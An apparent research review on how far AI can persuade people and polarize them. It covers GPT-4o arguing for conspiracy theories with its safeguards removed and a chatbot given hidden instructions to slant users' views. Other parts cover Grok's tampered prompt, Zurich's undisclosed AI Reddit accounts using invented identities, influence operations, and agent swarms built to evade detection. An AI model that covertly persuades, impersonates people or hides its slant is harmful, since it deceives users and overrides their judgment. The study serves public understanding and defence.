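*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can change people's belief in conspiracy theories, which are usually false. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger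 and reported learning more new information than those who heard the case against it.

When the researchers told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0. Part of the drop came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was still only 64 percent of its earlier size, although conversations contained almost as many relevant factual claims as before.

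False claims seem to add most to a model's persuasiveness when true ones are scarce. A model gains little by inventing evidence on an ordinary policy question, because either side can find plenty of real evidence. Inventing evidence helps more when the model argues for a false theory, which has less real evidence behind it. Accurate claims can still mislead, for instance when a model lists real coincidences and leaves out their ordinary explanation.

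### How much personal information adds

Several other experiments also found little benefit from personalization. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested messages in which GPT-4 adopted the language and beliefs of the reader's own party. Among 4,955 Americans, these messages were about 1.2 points more persuasive than GPT-4's ordinary ones when they argued for a position and about 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against it, but both differences could be due to chance. Readers could identify the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 percent of the time, so a better imitation might have been more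 persuasive.

The best-known evidence that personalization makes models more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was debating. *Sensed but Not Told* also cites evidence that messages matched to people's personalities or values can be more persuasive than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic appeals in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

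These studies tested different kinds of personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between signalling that a message is meant for its reader, giving people information about themselves, and matching the content to whatever drives their behaviour. Starting a letter with someone's name only signals that it is meant for them. A chatbot can match its content to a person without any file on them, by answering the objection they actually raise. People in the levers study were already explaining their views in conversation, so its estimate of about 0.4 points is what personal details add on top of that.

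Personalization also works only if people respond differently to the same message, and these differences appear small for political advertisements. Shen and colleagues likewise found that background details did little to improve forecasts of how much someone's beliefs would change. Most of the tests used a few survey answers, though, and years of private messages might reveal much more. There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalization.

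### What this means for a manual

A manual for changing opinions on policy may need very little psychology. Instructing a model to supply facts increased its persuasiveness about as much as using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations, and neither method required a profile of the target. A campaign today would do better to spend its effort on getting people into a conversation than on collecting personal data, which Cambridge Analytica advertised as the source of its persuasive power.

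Combining methods gives a larger effect. In the levers study, the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal information moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. People who were initially opposed moved by 26.5 points. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, almost 30 percent of them inaccurate. Newer models may make that many claims without special training. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a newer model given the same persuasion instructions made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the levers study, although nobody has directly compared how many claims the models make.

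The results support the strong form of the prediction much less, because that form requires words that work on a particular person, and personal information has so far added very little to the average effect. The reward model shows that a machine can learn which replies work better and use them on strangers, but the benefit was a few points.

Supplying more facts also works for fewer goals than a general manual of manipulation would have to cover. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conditions in which people felt they had learned most changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15). Someone who wants to take a victim's savings or make two groups hate each other can't assume that a longer list of facts will work, and the list has no effect if the person stops reading.

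## Can conversational AI shift the opinions of a whole population?

A chatbot can shift a population's opinions only if enough people talk to it about the right subject. In most persuasion experiments, researchers made sure of this by paying people to have the conversation. A campaign has no such guarantee. Its effect on average opinion is roughly

shift = *r* × *e* × *k*

where *r* is the share of the population that has the conversation, *e* is the average effect on those people straight afterwards, and *k* is the fraction of the effect that is left when it matters, for instance on voting day. The laboratory experiments measured *e* well, and their follow-ups give a rough idea of *k*. Much less is known about *r*.

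### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, so it could try stealth persuasion, slipping arguments into ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well stealth persuasion works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and the other usual features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks and paid everyone who held at least ten conversations a week.

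In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view of basic income.

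The researchers chose basic income, a subject on which opinions should have been easy to shift. Few Americans have firm views about it, politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated answers to one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as votes. Stealth persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The overt conversation changed it by 21 points, but this overstates how far opinions moved. The researchers counted neutral answers as votes against, so a small step from neutral to mild support counted as a changed vote. On the original five-point scales, the overt conversation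 moved people by about half a point.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see the chatbot mention basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested questions about the economy to its home page. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had seen a mention, but basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of their conversations.

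If the weak result were due to the 40 percent of people who saw no mention, the effect on those who did see one should have been close to that of the overt conversation. Dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives only about 0.057 SD per exposed person. Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation, counting only people to whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, and got 0.068 SD. Missing exposure therefore explains about a factor of two of the tenfold gap between the weak result and the effect of the overt conversation.

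Forgetting may explain another factor of two. The researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation within minutes, while some people in the stealth group had heard their last argument weeks before. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on those who heard the argument was about 0.14 SD. This comparison is rough because people chose what to talk about and when.

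The remaining gap, between 0.14 and 0.36 SD, probably comes from how little the chatbot said about basic income. Sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. A passing remark can't contain many facts or answer an objection. Repetition didn't help either, since people whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest but were no more persuaded.

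The chatbot's hidden instructions had a larger effect when everyone had a reason to discuss the subject, so secrecy itself was not the main obstacle. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to defend social media's effects on mental health. Their opinions moved by 0.17 SD compared with people who got a balanced account, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero, after nine weeks.

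A chatbot would have even fewer chances to discuss most other political subjects than to discuss basic income. Economic problems made up 1.8 percent of conversations on the service, and everyday questions about money and work another 4.5 percent. Immigration made up 0.3 percent and abortion 0.04 percent.

A determined company could go further than the researchers did by training a model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions, feeding it slanted sources, or having it argue more often. Velez and colleagues think that arguing more often would get a company caught. Even with their cautious version, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and pushy, and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so it isn't clear that a company would lose many customers.

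The experiment also can't show what years of slanted answers would do. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up over eight weeks, and the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because they had found so little effect to track.

### What a campaign could gain

An overt campaign strongly affects the people it reaches, but it has to get them to talk. Suppose a campaign gets 5 percent of 10 million voters, or 500,000 people, to have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast, and combine this invented reach with effects from two earlier experiments: the comparison with human experts by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the study of the 2024 American presidential election.

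| What the campaign wants to change | Effect on each person reached | Shift across all voters, straight afterwards | Shift across all voters, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a policy (0 to 100 scale) | 12.9 points | 0.65 points | 0.10 points, after five to ten months |
| Intention to vote for a candidate | 2.1 points | 0.11 points | 0.04 points, after about a month |

The candidate's campaign gains about 10,500 votes if people vote the next day and about 3,500 if they vote a month later. Either number could decide a very close election, especially since a vote taken from the opponent changes the margin by two, but neither would change the result of most elections. The calculation also assumes that stated intentions turn into votes, that voters respond as paid volunteers did, and that nobody passes the arguments on to friends.

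Reaching 5 percent would be hard. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and offered to pay them, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Taking part required about three months, so an invitation to a ten-minute chat should do better. If the campaign reached only one voter in a thousand, it would gain about 210 votes.

A chatbot company has the opposite problem, because it can reach many people but has little effect on them. On the basic income ballot, an overt campaign with a 21-point effect that reached 5 percent of voters would change the result by about 1 point (21 × 0.05). A stealth campaign would have to reach every voter in the country to do the same, assuming its 1-point effect is real.

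### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the popular chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, for political ends. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok answered and then talked at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). It did much the same when someone asked about another player's salary, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

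xAI, the company that makes Grok, blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. It didn't say who was responsible, as Cheddar notes. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up round-the-clock monitoring, SpaceDaily reports.

Nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone's mind about South Africa, but the episode shows how easily one person with access can change what a chatbot tells a very large audience. It was an inept attempt at persuasion, because users notice when a question about baseball gets an answer about farm murders. Omissions are harder to spot. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact, X users discovered that someone had altered Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Musk. A more careful omission might have gone unnoticed for a long time.

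### Secret accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. According to their preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked the winner in a knockout tournament.

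The report covers the 478 posts that nobody later deleted. Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17 percent of the time. Replies that also used the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from past posts, earned one 18 percent of the time. The rate was 9 percent for replies from a model trained on comments that had won deltas, and about 3 percent for ordinary users' comments. Personal information made almost no difference, and imitating successful persuaders didn't help, which matches what the levers study found with paid participants.

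This came closer to real covert use than the basic income experiment, whose participants had agreed to take part in a study, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of under 8 percent. The preliminary report left out more than half of the posts, which may explain some of the difference between its success rate and this one. Even 8 percent is more than twice the human rate, but the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and their system picked the best of 16 drafts, which ordinary users don't do.

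Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of their success may have come from this invented experience, which a dishonest human could also have used. A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion. The people who award deltas have asked to hear the other side, may have changed their minds about only one detail, and were not asked weeks later what they believed.

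The researchers wrote that no forum user had said they suspected an AI was writing the comments, which may be the most useful result for a propagandist. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning after the forum's moderators complained. After the moderators made the experiment public, Reddit prepared legal demands and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media.

### The GoLaxy documents

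GoLaxy is a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. In 2025, Goldstein and Benson released a leaked archive of its internal documents through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the documents describe a persuasion system that would collect millions of social media posts, build a psychological profile of each target, and use a language model to run a fake persona suited to that target and adapt it during the conversation.

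The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) describes what the company claimed to have done. The company said it held profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and tracked more than 2,000 other American public figures. It also said that during the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 security law, it had identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts and sent out messages that played down opposition to the law. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. Taipei Times (2026) reports on more leaked documents about a database of Taiwanese politicians, meant to aid campaigns to divide the island's society.

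The documents contain much less about results. GoLaxy boasted that its system had "already produced certain political effects", a claim too vague to assess. During the pandemic it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, but public opposition later forced the government to drop that policy. In Taiwan, the party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency, though in a weaker position, and experts disagree about whether GoLaxy influenced the outcome. The documents don't show whether the company ever used its system to write and send propaganda automatically. Former American officials said they had seen no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. The company denies building bot networks or psychological profiles.

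Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so many of them describe what GoLaxy hoped to do when good language models were not yet cheap. They also resemble Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch, including the psychological profiles, and GoLaxy also had a customer to impress. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations and takes the company seriously, told the Times that such operations "are harder than they sound".

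### Operations that AI companies have caught

Influence operations are organized, usually covert efforts to shape a population's opinions. AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and they publish accounts of the operations they shut down. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and hackers as well as influence operations, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Most of these networks had added AI to methods they already used.

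Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the most advanced influence operation. A firm that seems to have sold influence to clients in several countries ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political personality. Claude wrote their posts and decided which real users' posts each account should like, share, answer or ignore. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their content went viral, but the operator wanted them to build long-term relationships and express moderate opinions rather than go viral. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone's opinions changed.

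OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI found no sign that the first had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and it put the second in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their material spreads.

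A far more elaborate Russian operation that August promoted the "International Burke Institute", which called itself a community of experts and listed Noam Chomsky among them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles its investigators checked were copied from elsewhere. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising the institute's site. Few people saw a typical post, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of the scale's third category, which covers operations on several platforms that have begun to reach real audiences.

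Influence operations seem to lack an audience more than they lack good writing. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the attention posts got depended more on the popularity of the accounts that posted them than on the use of AI-written content. Tech Policy Press reports that a campaign against Taiwan's then president, which used AI-generated news presenters, got practically no response from real users.

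These reports cover only the operations that companies catch, and a careful operator can run an open model on private machines where no company is watching. The Breakout Scale is also a poor guide to persuasion by conversation, because it measures how far material spreads. A chatbot that talked privately with 10,000 voters for 15 minutes each would hardly register on the scale, yet judging by the laboratory results, it would change more minds than a post that a million people scroll past. None of the disclosures mentions a large operation of that kind. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operators have started to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, but nobody has published what effect those conversations had.

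### Swarms of AI personas

Some researchers expect propagandists to get around the shortage of willing listeners by surrounding people with AI agents instead of arguing with them one at a time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" of agents that keep the same identities over time, remember past exchanges, work towards shared goals while varying what they say, adjust to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Older bots repeat the same text on a schedule, so platforms can find them by looking for accounts that behave alike. Agents in a swarm could each have their own slang, habits and posting times, which would make them harder to find this way.

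A swarm would persuade people mainly by making a view look widely shared. Someone who sees forty people in three forums complain about the same court may conclude that distrust of the court is normal, even without hearing a good argument for it. Schroeder and colleagues think that what people's peers seem to believe changes their opinions more than evidence does.

This exploits a mistake about how much a crowd knows. If *n* people make separate judgements and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the crowd is only as informative as a smaller number of fully independent people:

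effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For 100 people, the effective number of independent opinions is 100 if there is no correlation and about 2 if the correlation is 0.5. If one operator controls all 100 accounts, the correlation is 1 and the effective number is 1. A reader who mistakes the accounts for 100 independent people gives the operator's opinion 100 times the weight it should have.

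Schroeder and colleagues write that a swarm could also bury a journalist in abuse that looks spontaneous, test thousands of wordings and keep the ones that work, or fill the web with text for other companies' models to learn from. They suspect that the pro-Kremlin network Pravda already does the last of these, because it copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit.

There is little evidence that swarms would change opinions. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional, and nobody has measured how a swarm affects the beliefs of a real community. The nearest real case is the operation with over 100 accounts that Anthropic shut down, and its effect is unknown. The Zurich accounts showed that AI comments can pass as human and persuade some people, but each account worked alone and made an argument. In the best-studied earlier operation, Russia's Internet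 Research Agency posted on Twitter around the 2016 American election. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff could not work fast enough or learn quickly enough from results, and that AI removes both limits. That may be true, but most voters never saw the agency's posts, and a swarm would still have to reach people who weren't already looking for such content.

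### Who would gain

Before language models, holding half a million persuasive conversations of 14 minutes each would have taken about 117,000 hours, or 65 people working full time for a year. A chatbot does nearly all of that work, so a small group can now run a campaign that once required a party or a government. Bans by one company won't stop such campaigns. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way.

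A small group still has to find half a million people willing to talk. This favours whoever already has an audience or can buy one, such as a rich campaign, a celebrity or a party with a good list of phone numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests could come to depend on access to the most capable AI, letting a campaign with a weak case beat one with better advocates. A better model helps, but at present reach seems to matter more. For a campaign that reaches 5 percent of voters, the newer GPT-4o's 3.5-point advantage in the levers study would add 0.18 points to the shift in average opinion. Doubling the reach to 10 percent would add 0.65 points.

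The companies that run popular chatbots are in the best position to shift opinion, because people come to them. They don't always need to work an argument into a conversation about something else, because some users raise politics themselves. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. In such conversations the user wants a full answer, as in the social media pilot, where hidden instructions worked fairly well. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is presumably undecided.

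A company that slanted those answers would risk being caught, because anyone can ask its chatbot the same question many times and compare the replies. Velez and colleagues think AI companies are more likely to promote policies that affect their own business than to take sides on abortion. Such policies could concern data centres, taxes on automation and the regulation of AI.

### When both sides use it

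If two campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, much of their effect should cancel out. Suppose one reaches 5 percent of voters and its opponent reaches 4 percent, and each moves the opinions of the people it talks to by 12.9 points in its own direction. The net shift across all voters is 12.9 × (0.05 − 0.04), or about 0.13 points, compared with 0.65 if only the first campaign used a chatbot. This assumes that the two effects subtract when the same voter talks to both chatbots, which the main experiments didn't test because each conversation had only one persuader. Such a voter might end up with their original opinion but better informed, or might stop listening after the first chatbot.

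The effects of opposing campaigns won't cancel out where one side controls the channels. GoLaxy seems to have aimed most of its work at people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and nobody on the mainland can legally run a rival campaign against the Communist Party. The effects may also fail to cancel out where only one side is willing to deceive and manipulate people. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could neutralize malicious ones, because honest groups can't impersonate people or exploit their fears, and because platforms tend to reward outrage over careful argument.

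Each side can also attack the other's chatbot instead of answering its arguments. In the experiment on economic misconceptions by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had first read a short message calling it politically biased against their side. Such a message costs a campaign far less than half a million conversations, and it works whether or not the accusation is true. If both sides spread it, chatbots could lose much of their power to persuade anyone about politics, including people who are mistaken about the facts.

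## Can a language model find the words that set people against each other?

Someone who wants discord doesn't need to convince anyone of a particular view. Suppose a town is divided over a wind farm. On a 0 to 100 scale of support, half the residents average 40 and the other half average 60. The developer's campaign tries to raise the town's average of 50. Someone who only wants discord would want the two halves to move to 30 and 70. The town's average would still be 50, so the usual measure of persuasion would show no effect.

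The change appears in the spread of opinions instead. For two halves of equal size with averages *a* and *b*, and a variance of *w* within each half,

total variance = *w* + (*a* − *b*)² / 4

If *w* is 100, the total variance rises from 200 to 500. An argument that backfires is a failure for the developer, but it helps anyone who wants both sides to harden their positions.

### Disagreement and dislike

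People can disagree about a wind farm and stay friends, so political scientists separate disagreement on issues from affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. If they later give the other party 15, the gap grows to 60, even if their views on policy haven't changed.

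In the United States, this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Researchers disagree about how far such dislike leads to political violence or weakens support for democracy.

### Scissor statements

The best-known description of a machine for producing discord is fictional. In *Sort by Controversial* (2018), a short story by the American blogger Scott Alexander, programmers at a small advertising firm train a neural network to predict how people on Reddit will vote on a post. They then train it to predict controversy, which the narrator describes as the total number of votes multiplied by how evenly they are split. With *u* upvotes and *d* downvotes,

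controversy = (*u* + *d*) × min(*u*, *d*) / max(*u*, *d*)

A post with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes scores about 111, while one with 500 of each scores 1,000. The programmers run the network in reverse to generate the text with the highest predicted score. This is the predict-and-search loop with controversy as its goal.

They try it on their own firm's discussion forum, and it produces a statement about how to design their software. Two of the programmers find the statement obviously right and two find it obviously wrong. After five hours of argument their boss fires two of them, and lawsuits and violence follow. No one remembers until the argument is over that a machine wrote the statement to be as controversial as possible.

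The programmers call the network a scissor, and the statements it produces have become known as scissor statements. Such a statement looks trivially true to some people and trivially false to others, so neither side sees anything to debate. It can split people who were on the same side until they read it. It does no harm on a list, but when people discuss it, each side concludes that the other must be stupid or lying. An experimenter could test for these properties by checking whether people find a statement obvious, whether the split follows party lines, and whether the two camps like each other less after talking about it.

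The network in the story would probably fail such a test. Votes show which posts divide Reddit's users, but not whether those users went on to hate each other. A search for the highest score would also run into extrapolation error, as it does in the story when the programmers ask for the most popular headlines and get absurd ones.

Later, the narrator recognizes five real American controversies among the network's top hundred statements and suspects that someone else has built a scissor. Four of the five began before the programmers built their own. It isn't surprising that a program trained on past controversies produces them, as one reader remarked in MetaFilter's discussion of the story, *Sort By Controversial* (2019).

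Other readers there thought the story had cause and effect the wrong way round, because people were already divided about race and patriotism when the football player Colin Kaepernick knelt during the national anthem, and his protest gave them something to fight over. One reader argued that a true scissor statement would have to cut across existing ideologies, like the 2015 photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. The dress split people who had no earlier quarrel, but hardly anyone hated the other side, whereas there is plenty of hatred over abortion between people who were already divided.

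### Asking ChatGPT for scissor statements

In *Real Life Sort by Controversial*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user describes asking the free version of ChatGPT for scissor statements, which it provided. Over several rounds, the user asked for more emotion and personal detail, then for statements aimed at LessWrong's readers.

Commenters mostly judged the attempt a failure. They said the model had just taken a side in well-known controversies and used obnoxious language. Without that language, the same positions would have surprised nobody. One commenter already agreed with most of the statements meant to divide LessWrong. Another noticed that all the political statements took the left-wing side. None of the statements seemed obviously true to some readers and obviously false to others. One commenter blamed language models' tendency to give the most generic answer they can. The user later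 spent an hour trying to sharpen a single statement and reported that it "didn't get much sharper".

This is weak evidence about what models can do. Commenters thought the model was probably GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Unlike the machine in the story, it received no data from the user on how people react and had no way to learn from failures. Nobody measured whether the statements divided anyone. One commenter pointed out that some would probably start a fight in the right forum, but people already post similar things there without a model's help.

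### Hostile arguments

*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) is a more careful test of whether a model's words can harden opinions. Earlier studies had rarely found that opposing arguments make people more extreme. Velez and Liu suspected that those studies had used issues people didn't care enough about, so in five experiments they asked Americans to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 then wrote arguments against that position.

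In the first two experiments, participants read short, neutral arguments. These had little effect beyond making people slightly less certain in some cases. In the third, participants read a passionate but civil paragraph. Their agreement with their own position fell by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read an unrelated text.

In their fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, Velez and Liu told the model to write an emotionally charged paragraph that directly attacked what the person had said. They also changed the questions, because 71 percent of people in the first experiment had given the highest possible certainty before they read anything, so their answers could not rise. The new questions asked how willing people were to defend their position, for instance in a public interview, and how much they would sacrifice for it. The hostile paragraph raised willingness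 to defend the position by 0.19 points and willingness to sacrifice for it by 0.18. The increase in willingness to sacrifice was a little over half the difference between the least and most politically knowledgeable people in the control group.

The fifth experiment compared both kinds of paragraph using the new questions:

| Change compared with an unrelated text | Civil argument | Hostile argument |
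|---|---|---|
| Willingness to defend the position | −0.22 | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to sacrifice for it | +0.09 (could be chance) | +0.20 |

The hostile argument hardened people on only one of the two measures this time, and the 0.11-point gap between the hostile and civil arguments on that measure could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on the other measure, willingness to defend a position, which the civil argument reduced and the hostile one did not. Hostility seems at least to cancel the effect of a good argument, and sometimes to reverse it.

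This technique requires much less skill than persuasion. The model needed only one sentence about the person's views and an instruction to be unpleasant, and an angry human could do the same. A model, however, could attack a million people, each over the issue they care about most. The experiments may understate the effect of real abuse, because each person read just one paragraph and the researchers filtered out derogatory language. The researchers asked people about their own positions but not their feelings towards opponents, so the results don't show whether the paragraphs increased affective polarization.

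### Which posts models choose

A model can also stir up conflict without writing anything, by choosing which human posts people see. Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok would take over the ranking of posts on X, and by November it was ranking both of the site's main feeds. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested how GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash make such choices. They repeatedly gave the models 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten, using six instructions. The models considered 540,000 posts in all, counting repeats.

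A classifier scored each post from 0 to 1 for how polarized it was. The posts the models chose scored about 0.13 higher on average than the pool they chose from. The difference was 0.23 when the researchers asked for posts that would provoke debate, and 0.21 when the instruction was only "Rank these posts." The models also favoured polarized posts when asked for informative ones (0.15), although all three then avoided posts with toxic language. Claude and Gemini chose more toxic posts when asked for engaging ones.

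These results may reflect the posts' subject matter more than their divisiveness. Pagan and colleagues scored polarization with a program that researchers had developed to sort tweets by topic, and they used the same program to label topics. With the plain instruction, the share of posts about news and social concerns rose by 35 percentage points on X, while posts about daily life became rarer. A model that ranks a post about a new law as more relevant than one about somebody's lunch would appear to prefer polarized content. The models also had no information about the reader or each post's popularity, which real feeds use. No people read the chosen posts, so the study can't show whether such a feed would make anyone angrier.

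### Changing what people see

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days, they moved these posts down in some users' feeds, and those users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 degrees. Another group saw more of these posts, and their feelings cooled by a similar amount. This is the most direct evidence that someone could use a language model to increase dislike between parties, though the model only sorted posts that people had already written.

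Stray and colleagues tried to reduce dislike over a much longer period. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept their ordinary feeds, and the rest got one of five new ranking systems. The first favoured posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and the second did the same but also pushed down insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties, and the fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

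Together, the five systems reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows in two and a half years on average. Individually, only the system that pushed down insults and the one that added news had clear effects. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They tested ten outcomes, so a small effect on any one of them is weaker evidence than if they had tested only that one. But the extension didn't work on phones, where many people do most of their scrolling, so a change by the platforms themselves might have a larger effect.

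In experiments on Facebook and Instagram, cruder changes to people's feeds had no measurable effect on polarization. The experiments showed posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. Who people talk to may matter more than how their feeds are arranged. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports experiments in which affective polarization rose after people talked in like-minded groups and fell after they talked in mixed ones.

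Language models can also help people who disagree talk to each other. In a 2023 experiment, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had GPT-3 suggest more polite and understanding wording for one partner's messages. The other partner rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect opponents' right to argue their case, though neither side changed its views on guns. In 2024, Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model draft statements that groups with differing opinions could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their groups ended up less divided.

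### Political arguments on Reddit after ChatGPT

Most people who use a chatbot to write about politics want neither to mediate nor to cause trouble. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of this everyday use. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum, covering the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those used by each party's members of Congress.

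Compared with the year before, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 further left after the launch, and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 further right. The researchers calculate that this would push a typical comment on either side into the most extreme 30 percent. Such a small shift could do that only because most comments score very close to zero. Comments also became less hostile, so if both findings are right, disagreement grew while dislike fell.

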